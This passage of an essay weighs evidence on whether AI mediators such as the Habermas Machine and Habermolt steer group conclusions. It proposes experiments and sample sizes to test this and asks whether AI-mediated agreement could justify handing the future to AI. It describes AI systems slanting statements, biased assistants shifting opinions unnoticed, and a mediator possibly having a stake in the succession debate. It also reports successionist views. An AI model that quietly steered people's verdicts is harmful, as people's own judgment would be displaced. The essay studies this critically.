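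The Habermas Machine's assembly offers a rough test of whether people changed their views to match their group's majority. If 39% of people support a position, everyone else opposes it, and they form random groups of five, supporters will be the majority in about 30% of the groups. If every member then gave in to the majority, overall support would fall from 39% to 30%. Support for easier asylum instead rose from 39% to 51%. On prisons, complete conformity would have raised support from 60% to 68%, but it rose to 75%. The calculation is less exact if some of those who didn't support a position were undecided, as they may have been. Still, conformity within groups explains these two shifts poorly, which leaves learning and steering as the remaining explanations.

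Learning from a mediator and being steered by it can be hard to separate, even in principle. A mediator that passes on three true arguments for one side and none for the other both teaches people something and steers them. Asking people again months later doesn't separate the two either, because even the effect of open persuasion by an AI mostly faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The best evidence would come from changing the mediator while keeping everything else the same.

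### Human facilitators steer too

One could reply that human chairs have never been neutral either. Spada and Vreeland report that one of them sat in on the weekly meetings of the budget council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide public spending. He saw moderators try to influence the outcome by interrupting, shouting, arranging the agenda to suit themselves and threatening participants.

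Spada and Vreeland measured how much a moderator who argues for one option can sway a vote. In 2007 they let 107 politics students at Yale decide their own course requirements by a binding vote, after discussion in groups of about five. The students didn't know they were in an experiment. Some groups, chosen at random, had a neutral moderator, and the others had one who argued for a particular option. With neutral moderators, 83% voted for three short papers and 17% for one short paper and a long one. Moderators who favoured the three short papers raised support for them by 14 percentage points, out of a possible 17. Moderators who favoured the long paper raised its support by 20.5 points.

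Each of these percentages is based on a few dozen students, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger. The moderators both endorsed an option and gave reasons for it, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two mattered. Still, this is good evidence that a moderator can change how people vote on something that affects them.

In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (2006), Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu studied a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. The organisers picked discussion leaders at random from officials and civil society figures. According to Spada and Vreeland, differences between leaders explained over a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions.

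Facilitators don't always steer participants' views. In Tanzania, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss how to use the country's newly discovered natural gas. Deliberation increased support for independent oversight and for selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home. The researchers found no sign that facilitators or other group members had caused the changes. Perhaps the facilitators there had less stake in the answer, or the experts who addressed the participants had more influence.

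Groups can also hold discussions without a facilitator, with some drawbacks. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial in the London borough of Camden in which 41 residents discussed adult social care, partly with a trained facilitator and partly by themselves, with software prompting anyone who hadn't spoken. Between 83 and 93% felt they had opportunities to share their ideas in the sessions they ran themselves, but some of those groups ran out of things to say within 10 to 15 minutes. Software that only tracks time and speaking order can still influence who talks, but it can't add its own wording to the result.

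The fair standard for an AI mediator is a trained person doing the same job. The charity experiment had no human facilitators for comparison, partly because they are too expensive for five-minute meetings, according to *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. If AI mediators steer half as much as human ones, replacing people might reduce the problem within each group, although it also matters whether the same mediator serves every group. Nobody has compared AI and human mediators on a large enough scale to show how much each steers.

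### An experiment with several mediators

The experiment could start with each person writing a paragraph giving their opinion on a yes-or-no question before they know anything about a mediator. Researchers would then randomly assign people to groups of five. Two AI mediators from different developers and a trained human would each draft statements from every group's paragraphs. If one mediator mentions housing costs in nearly every statement about asylum and another hardly ever does, the difference must come from the mediators, because they had the same material.

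Each group would then see the work of only one mediator, chosen at random and not identified. In a fourth set of groups, members would read one another's opinions and vote without a mediator. Everyone would answer the original question again in private. If people mainly learn from one another's arguments, support should end up at about the same level under every mediator, whereas steering would produce different levels. To measure conformity, the researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the groups that the other members would see their final answers.

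Such an experiment needs a lot of people. Take as the target a difference of 5.5 points, the size of the largest shift in the charity experiment (though that was a share of money, not of votes). When about half the people say yes, the number needed under each mediator is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.055² ≈ 1,300

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The two factors of 0.5 are the shares saying yes and no, which determine how much the results vary by chance. The 2 accounts for chance variation in both groups.

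This formula treats people as independent, but members of a group influence each other. The study therefore needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between members' answers. For groups of five and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.4, so the study needs about 1,800 people, or roughly 360 groups, per mediator. The 0.1 is an assumption and may be too low, because mediators are supposed to bring members together. At 0.3, the study would need about 2,850 people per mediator.

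With the original assumption, the four conditions require about 7,300 people. Comparing every pair of conditions takes six comparisons, and the simplest correction for the extra risk of false positives raises the total to about 11,200. The organisers would have to recruit more to allow for dropouts. The second charity study recruited 796 people but finished with 675, because one person leaving made the whole group's data unusable. These numbers are large but not absurd, since the Habermas Machine's team tested 5,734 people.

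Researchers could save money by having each group answer several questions under different mediators, as the charity groups did with their three rounds. Each group would then serve as its own comparison. But a group may carry habits from one mediator to the next, and the charity groups did get slightly better at agreeing over the rounds.

The human-mediator condition needs many mediators. If one person mediated all 360 groups, the results would mostly reflect that person's habits. Thirty-six people mediating ten groups each would give a much better idea of what trained humans do and how much they differ.

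If support ended at 50% with one AI mediator and 56% with the human mediators, at least one of them must have affected the outcome, but researchers couldn't tell which from the numbers alone. A shift smaller than 5.5 points could also go undetected. Detecting a shift half that size would take four times as many people.

### What the remedies would catch

Organisers can limit a mediator's power without waiting for this experiment. An easy first step is to publish every candidate statement. Members could then spot a draft that most of them would have liked but the simulated election eliminated, and ask for a real vote. But 16 statements of 126 words each, the average length in one of the Habermas Machine experiments, come to about 2,000 words per question, which few people will read closely. Publication also can't reveal a compromise that the model never drafted, so members need the right to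 add a candidate of their own.

Tessler and colleagues propose letting people correct their predicted votes, which would catch errors that arise when a paragraph explains someone's first choice but not their second. The system could also ask a clarifying question when it is unsure. Neither measure would improve a poor set of options, and people who struggle to express their views may also struggle to check a list of predicted rankings. Someone could also misreport their ranking when correcting it, putting a popular option last to stop it from beating their favorite.

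For large groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest aggregating in stages. In their example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator writes a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. Residents can read the statement at each level, so they can judge whether their own table's statement was faithful and, if a view disappears, find out where.

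But stages create a new way to distort the result. Suppose there are ten people at each table, ten tables in each cluster and ten clusters. If a simple majority prevailed at each level, a view could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. Random seating makes this very unlikely, but the people who run the process must not be able to choose who sits where. A mediator looking for common ground should also do better than a bare majority vote. Even so, a minority of three in ten, spread evenly, would be outnumbered at every table, and its view might be left out of the first-stage statements, though it might survive if the same people sat together.

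Using several independent mediators would make part of the proposed experiment a routine check. If three systems write similar statements from the same opinions, the choice of system probably matters little. If the statements differ, the group needs to look more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence when the systems were trained on similar data, and Enríquez and colleagues point out that minority views are often scarce in language models' training texts. Somebody also has to decide what happens when the mediators disagree, which gives that person some of the influence a single mediator would have had.

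A minority report is published beside the group statement and gives the objections of those who reject it. It would show readers when the statement hides a serious disagreement, or when an official wrongly presents it as unanimous. The dissenters should write it themselves, since the mediator could soften their objections there too. But a minority report only helps people who still disagree at the end. Someone persuaded by a slanted set of arguments has no reason to dissent, so successful steering would make minority reports rarer.

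Letting participants set the question would address an influence that the other measures don't. A group asked how many refugees to admit could decide to discuss how to house them instead. But 1,000 people may suggest several hundred questions, and somebody has to merge, reword and shorten that list before anyone can vote. If an AI system does this, the group needs the same protections at the start of the process as at the end. A random sample of participants could instead do it by hand, which is slow but only has to happen once.

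## What the evidence implies for a verdict on AI succession

Any lesson about succession has to be inferred from experiments on asylum, prisons, charities and chatbots. The argument for caution goes like this:

1. An AI mediator can change what people conclude about a question of value.
2. The people it affects may not notice.
3. A worldwide verdict on succession would rely on a few mediators, or on many that make the same mistakes.
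4. Once humanity had carried out succession, nobody could undo it.
5. So agreement reached through AI mediation is weak ground for carrying it out.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that an irreversible act requires stronger evidence than a reversible one. A doctor wants a second opinion before an amputation but not before prescribing a painkiller. Someone persuaded by Derek Shiller's case for artificial replacement could object that waiting also means losing something, because the planet's resources could be supporting better lives in the meantime. But if that future would last millions of years, a century's delay would lose very little of it, while a mistaken handover could lose all of it. The argument from irreversibility has less force against a verdict to refuse succession, since people could reconsider later.

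### Which premises have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested the first two premises on questions other than AI succession. The third is a forecast about how humanity would organise the decision, and the fourth mostly follows from what succession would involve.

The evidence for the first premise is strongest when somebody has biased the AI on purpose. Slanted writing assistants moved people's average opinion across four topics, including two that are plainly about values, the death penalty and votes for felons. There is much less evidence for group mediators that nobody had slanted. Mediation may have reduced one charity's share of a budget by 5.5 percentage points. In the Habermas Machine's assembly, support for easier asylum rose from 39% to 51%, and nobody knows how much of the rise the machine caused, if any. But if it caused even two of those 12 points, there would have been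 no majority without it.

Opinions on succession might move more easily than opinions on asylum, because most people have probably never thought about succession. In the experiment on search summaries, summaries of a topic's benefits swayed people less if they knew the topic well. But many people may reject human extinction so firmly that no wording would change their minds. The effects of a single persuasive conversation mostly faded within months, so a verdict that people confirmed a year later would be safer than one they gave at the end of a session. Nobody has measured what happens to people who consult the same mediator for decades, as they might in a long reflection.

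The studies of biased assistants and summaries are good evidence for the second premise as it applies to individuals. Enríquez and colleagues describe a related "bias blind spot", in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although both were equally biased. A mediator that met people privately and flattered each of them might therefore seem fair to everyone, whatever it then wrote. It is less clear how often members of a group would miss a slanted group statement, since they could discuss it with people who disagreed with them. Outsiders can also notice what participants miss, as the charity researchers apparently did, but this only helps if they run the comparison before anyone acts on the verdict.

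The third premise could be false, since every country could commission its own mediator and some could rely on people instead. But few companies can build leading models, and those models learn from similar text. Enríquez and colleagues report that the values language models express are closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The people whose ratings help train the models also come disproportionately from rich Western democracies. Two hundred national mediators built on such models might all give too little weight to, say, a duty to one's ancestors to continue the family line.

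Extinction is permanent, which supports the fourth premise, but succession could happen in stages. People could reverse an early stage, such as letting AI systems run a ministry, so a mediated vote for such a trial would need much less justification. The danger is that a society might pass the last reversible stage without recognising it.

### Why more groups would not cure a shared error

Suppose each mediator shifts its group's support for succession by a random amount, typically 5 percentage points up or down. If 100 groups each have an independent mediator, most of the shifts cancel out, and the average is typically off by 5/√100, or 0.5 points. If all 100 groups use the same mediator, every group shifts by the same amount, so the average is still typically off by 5 points.

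Real mediators would probably fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two mediators' errors and n is the number of groups, the typical error of the average is

5 × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

The table shows the result for several values of ρ. The last column gives the chance that 100 groups would report a majority for succession if real support were only 45%, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

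| Correlation between errors | Typical error, 100 groups | Typical error, 10,000 groups | Chance of a false majority, 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5 | 0.05 | Practically zero |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4% |
| 1 (one shared mediator) | 5 | 5 | 16% |

With a correlation of 0.3, a hundredfold increase in the number of groups barely reduces the error, and any number of mediators reduces it no more than about three independent ones would.

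A larger sample can make a wrong answer look certain, because the margin of error covers only chance differences in who took part, not the error the mediator introduces. Suppose real support is 48% and a shared mediator raises measured support to 53%. With 1,000 people, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so a careful reader would see that the majority was in doubt. With 100,000 people, the margin would shrink to 0.3 points, and the same reader would conclude that a majority definitely favoured succession.

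How much a reported majority should change someone's mind also depends on whether the mediators were independent. An official might think there is a 10% chance that 55% of people would favour succession on reflection, and a 90% chance that 45% would. She then hears that 100 mediated groups have produced a majority in favour. If their mediators were independent, she can be almost sure that the majority is real. If the groups shared one mediator, they would report a majority 84% of the time when real support was 55% and 16% of the time when it was 45%, so her 10% should rise to only about 37%. In both cases, she has evidence only about what people would think on reflection, not about whether they would be right.

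The 5-point figure is an assumption, though the possible charity shift was about that size. Comparing AI mediators with each other can't measure an error they all share, so the most important comparison would be with trained human mediators who hadn't used the same AI systems to prepare.

### Habermolt: AI representatives that deliberate for people

Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, provides some evidence on how alike AI systems can be. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 deliberations with 159 agents. The site is the closest thing so far to the AI-accelerated reflection that some people imagine.

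An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through open deliberations and joins those where it judges it knows the user well enough. It writes an opinion for the user and ranks the candidate statements. It can also read everyone else's opinions and add a candidate if it thinks an important position is missing. The Schulze method then picks the winner, as in the Habermas Machine. Deliberations have no rounds and no automatic end, so the winner can change whenever an agent joins or a user edits something. Users don't need to be present and may not know about most of the deliberations their agents have joined.

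The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each deliberation, and the average was 0.745 when agents wrote from their notes, compared with 0.649 when they had just interviewed the user on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

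Users could also connect agents that ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of language models, but these agents' opinions were just as similar (0.747). Low and colleagues suggest that this similarity is a fairly general property of language models on such topics. This supports the third premise, since mediators from different companies might share their errors too. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may have more distinctive views. Two opinions can also open with the same phrase and still disagree.

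Results can also depend heavily on which AI does the judging. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten deliberations. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each statement represented a given user better than a baseline that a model had written in one go. When the writing model was told to be specific, its statement beat the baseline in 26% of GPT's clear verdicts but 87% of Claude's. Low and colleagues say that agents did not recognise this specific statement as their own, but only GPT's verdicts support that. Both models did rate the website's usual winner above the baseline. The study did not ask the users which statements they preferred, so neither model's verdicts can be checked against the users' own.

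Users can correct anything their agents have written, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only eight of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the website's own agents ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. If billions of people had agents in a deliberation about succession, the fact that most hadn't corrected their agents would be poor evidence that they consented.

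Using agents to speed up the long reflection also raises a deeper problem. Low and colleagues point out that deliberation is supposed to change the people who take part, and that Habermolt leaves most of the deliberation to agents. The agents might get through a thousand years' worth of argument in a weekend, but the people they represent would hold the same views as before. The agents' conclusion might be wise, but it would not be humanity's considered judgment until people had worked through the reasons themselves, which would take up much of the time the agents had saved.

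### Who favours succession and who opposes it

Supporters of succession argue for it on different grounds. Shiller argued that artificial creatures could have better lives. Richard Sutton treats succession as inevitable, and Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AI might "displace us from existence". Dan Faggella compares consciousness to a flame that humanity carries for now. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he asked at his New York symposium whether AI should take over if it could carry the flame much further.

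Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. One researcher from a major AI company told the Vox reporter that it would be acceptable for humans not to survive, because AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Vox also reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015, when Musk disagreed with him about letting digital minds take over. In October 2026 Musk himself wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) recounts that many readers took this as support for replacing humanity, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying.

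Opponents are at least as varied. Pope Leo wrote in an encyclical that people have a pressing duty to "remain profoundly human". The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and its signatories include the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. The Vox article objects on philosophical grounds that successionists ask which species is more valuable as if one could answer from no particular point of view. Its author thinks value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. Much of the disagreement is about whether this is right. Shiller's argument has some force if a world full of happy machines is good whether or not any human cares about it, but if its value depends on who is doing the valuing, humans need not give way to creatures with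 better lives.

Polls suggest that most Americans would side with the opponents. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that in a Blue Rose Research survey of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. These questions were about futures that AI companies describe as successes. But fewer than half, 45%, wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.

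The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found even larger majorities among 1,004 likely voters. Asked to choose between two visions, 80% chose the one in which humans stay in charge and 10% chose the other. But the first vision also included protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies, while the second combined fast progress with light rules. Someone who wanted both fast progress and protection for children had to give up one of them. The Institute campaigns on this subject, and grouping the options this way can inflate a majority. On the narrower question of whether AI must stay under human control, 77% still said yes.

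Wording may also explain an apparent contradiction about AI systems' own interests. In the Blue Rose survey, 72% opposed legal rights for AI. In a 2023 survey described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 50.4% agreed that people must respect the personhood of language models if these develop the capacity to suffer. Personhood and legal rights differ, and opinion may have changed between the surveys. But respondents to the earlier question had to imagine a machine that could suffer, and a mediator could include or leave out that premise in every statement it wrote.

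None of these figures directly measures what people think of succession. A person may dislike the idea of an AI government and still be glad for AI systems to inherit the Earth if humanity dies out for other reasons.

### How succession differs from the questions tested

The Habermas Machine had nothing to gain from a reduction in the number of prisoners or the price of childcare. An AI system that mediated a debate on succession might have an interest in the outcome, if such systems can have interests, and its developer almost certainly would. The system could be biased for or against succession. For example, a company worried about its reputation might train its model to reject succession whatever the arguments. Human mediators would not be neutral either, because the debate would be about replacing their own species.

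Some of those affected by AI succession, including future people and future AI systems, could not take part in reaching a verdict. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some group members' opinions, someone else in the group may still have held a similar view, but future people and AI systems may have no one who shares theirs. In the 2023 survey, 67.9% agreed that people must not cause language models unnecessary suffering if the models could suffer, so many participants might want to consider the interests of AI systems. They would still have to guess what those interests were. Giving AI systems a vote would cause a different problem, because a system's owner could gain votes by copying it.

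Compromise is also harder over succession. The charity groups could split a budget 40/30/30, but human extinction has no partial version. Humanity could keep the Earth and leave the rest of the galaxy to AI systems, which many people on both sides might accept. AI systems would then be the main inhabitants of the future, which is one of the usual meanings of succession, even though no human would have lost anything. Whether this is a compromise or a victory for one side depends on the definition of succession.

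Other key words are just as unsettled. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the usual label hides an important group of people who want "posthumans" to take over from our species but insist that these be transformed humans, perhaps uploaded to computers. They can oppose AI succession and still expect biological humanity to disappear. The Pope, someone who plans to upload himself, and the researcher who thinks the human spirit will live on in software could therefore all endorse "Humanity must survive." "Flourishing" has the same problem, since Faggella hopes that AI could have forms of bliss that humans can't imagine. A mediator searching for widely acceptable wording would tend to find such words, because each person can read them in their own way.

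A mediator could also influence the verdict by how it described people. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* lists ideas that make replacement seem less tragic, such as a focus on human cruelty and irrationality. A statement that mentioned wars and factory farms before raising the question of succession would be accurate but would make humanity harder to defend.

### Five opinions and two group statements

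Suppose five people give a mediator these opinions on succession:

- **Farah:** "Our children should inherit the Earth. I don't mind AI systems settling places where people can't live."
- **Gus:** "If AI systems could have far better lives than ours, it would be selfish to stand in their way, as long as no living person has to make room."
- **Hana:** "We don't know whether these systems feel anything. We might be handing the world to nobody."
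- **Ivo:** "I expect people to merge with machines sooner or later, and I'd like to have the choice."
- **June:** "No company should decide this for us. I could live with whatever people around the world freely chose."

The mediator could write a statement that permits succession with conditions:

"Humanity may hand over its leading role to AI systems once there is strong evidence that they are conscious and live well, provided that people around the world freely agree, no living person has to make way, and anyone who wants to can merge with them."

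Gus, Hana, Ivo and June could all accept this. Farah could not. But the mediator could also write a refusal with exceptions:

"Humanity should not hand over its leading role to AI systems. As exceptions, AI systems may settle places where people cannot live, individuals may merge with machines, and people around the world may freely agree to reopen the question."

This time Farah, Hana, Ivo and June could accept the statement and Gus could not. A newspaper could truthfully use the same five people's opinions to report that four out of five supported handing the future to AI, or that four out of five opposed it, and the mediator would not have misquoted anybody.

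The two statements would lead to different actions. If scientists announced that AI systems were conscious and lived well, a worldwide vote for the first statement could be taken as permission to begin the succession. Under the second, humanity would stay in charge until people chose to reopen the question. The first statement also requires somebody to decide what counts as strong evidence, and that might be another AI system.

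If the group ranked both statements, Farah's and Gus's votes would cancel out, and the other three would decide the result. Their opinions don't show which statement they would prefer. A mediator that predicted their rankings would have to rely on what other people liked, so the result would depend on its training. Asking the three directly would solve that problem, but only if the mediator had drafted both statements. If it tended to look for conditions under which something might be allowed, it could produce the first kind of statement in thousands of groups, and each would report 80% support.

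All five might accept a third statement, that nobody should hand over humanity's leading role until there is strong evidence that AI systems are conscious and people around the world have agreed. Farah would see this as a way to block a handover and Gus as a plan for one, but both could sign it today.

### What might happen without AI mediation

If people avoided AI mediation altogether, they might end up with no verdict on succession rather than a more careful one, while companies built ever more capable systems and governments argued about whether to stop them. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence in September 2026 and that President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race. Neither man proposed consulting the rest of the world. A small number of developers could settle much of the question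 by what they build, and some of their employees apparently welcome succession. A flawed mediator that gave a billion people some say could be a great improvement on that.

AI mediators also have a practical advantage over human ones, because organisers can rerun them. They can store the exact model, its instructions and every draft, then run the same opinions through it again in a different order or through a competing model. A human chair can't repeat a meeting without remembering the first one. A rerun can show how much the statements depend on the mediator, but not how much the participants did, because people who have read one statement can't respond as if they hadn't. Organisers would also need the right to keep a copy of the model, since companies often replace their models. Human facilitators are not automatically a safe alternative, as the students' vote at Yale showed.

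The risk from an AI mediator depends on its task. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement among positions people have written from AI that generates a consensus statement. They think generating statements risks replacing human deliberation. For succession, finding agreement seems clearly better, because a person would be responsible for every sentence on the ballot. The mediator would still have influence, as Polis shows, but outsiders can check a published ranking formula more easily than a language model's choice of words.

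The mediator could also work on easier questions first. People who will never agree on whether AI should replace humanity may agree on who should decide, what evidence they would need and how long to wait. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), for example, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. In the Institute's poll, 69% agreed with a similar proposal and 9% disagreed. A mistake about waiting is also easier to correct than a mistake about succession, so AI-mediated agreement would be a more reasonable basis for a decision to wait than for a decision on succession.

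Delay is not always so popular, though. In a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, reported by The Blaze, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. The questions and samples differed, but "not until it is safe" is probably easier to accept than "stop now". Mediators looking for agreement would tend to choose the first wording, which leaves open who decides when it is safe. A delay also has no effect unless somebody can enforce it on the companies and governments that never agreed to it.
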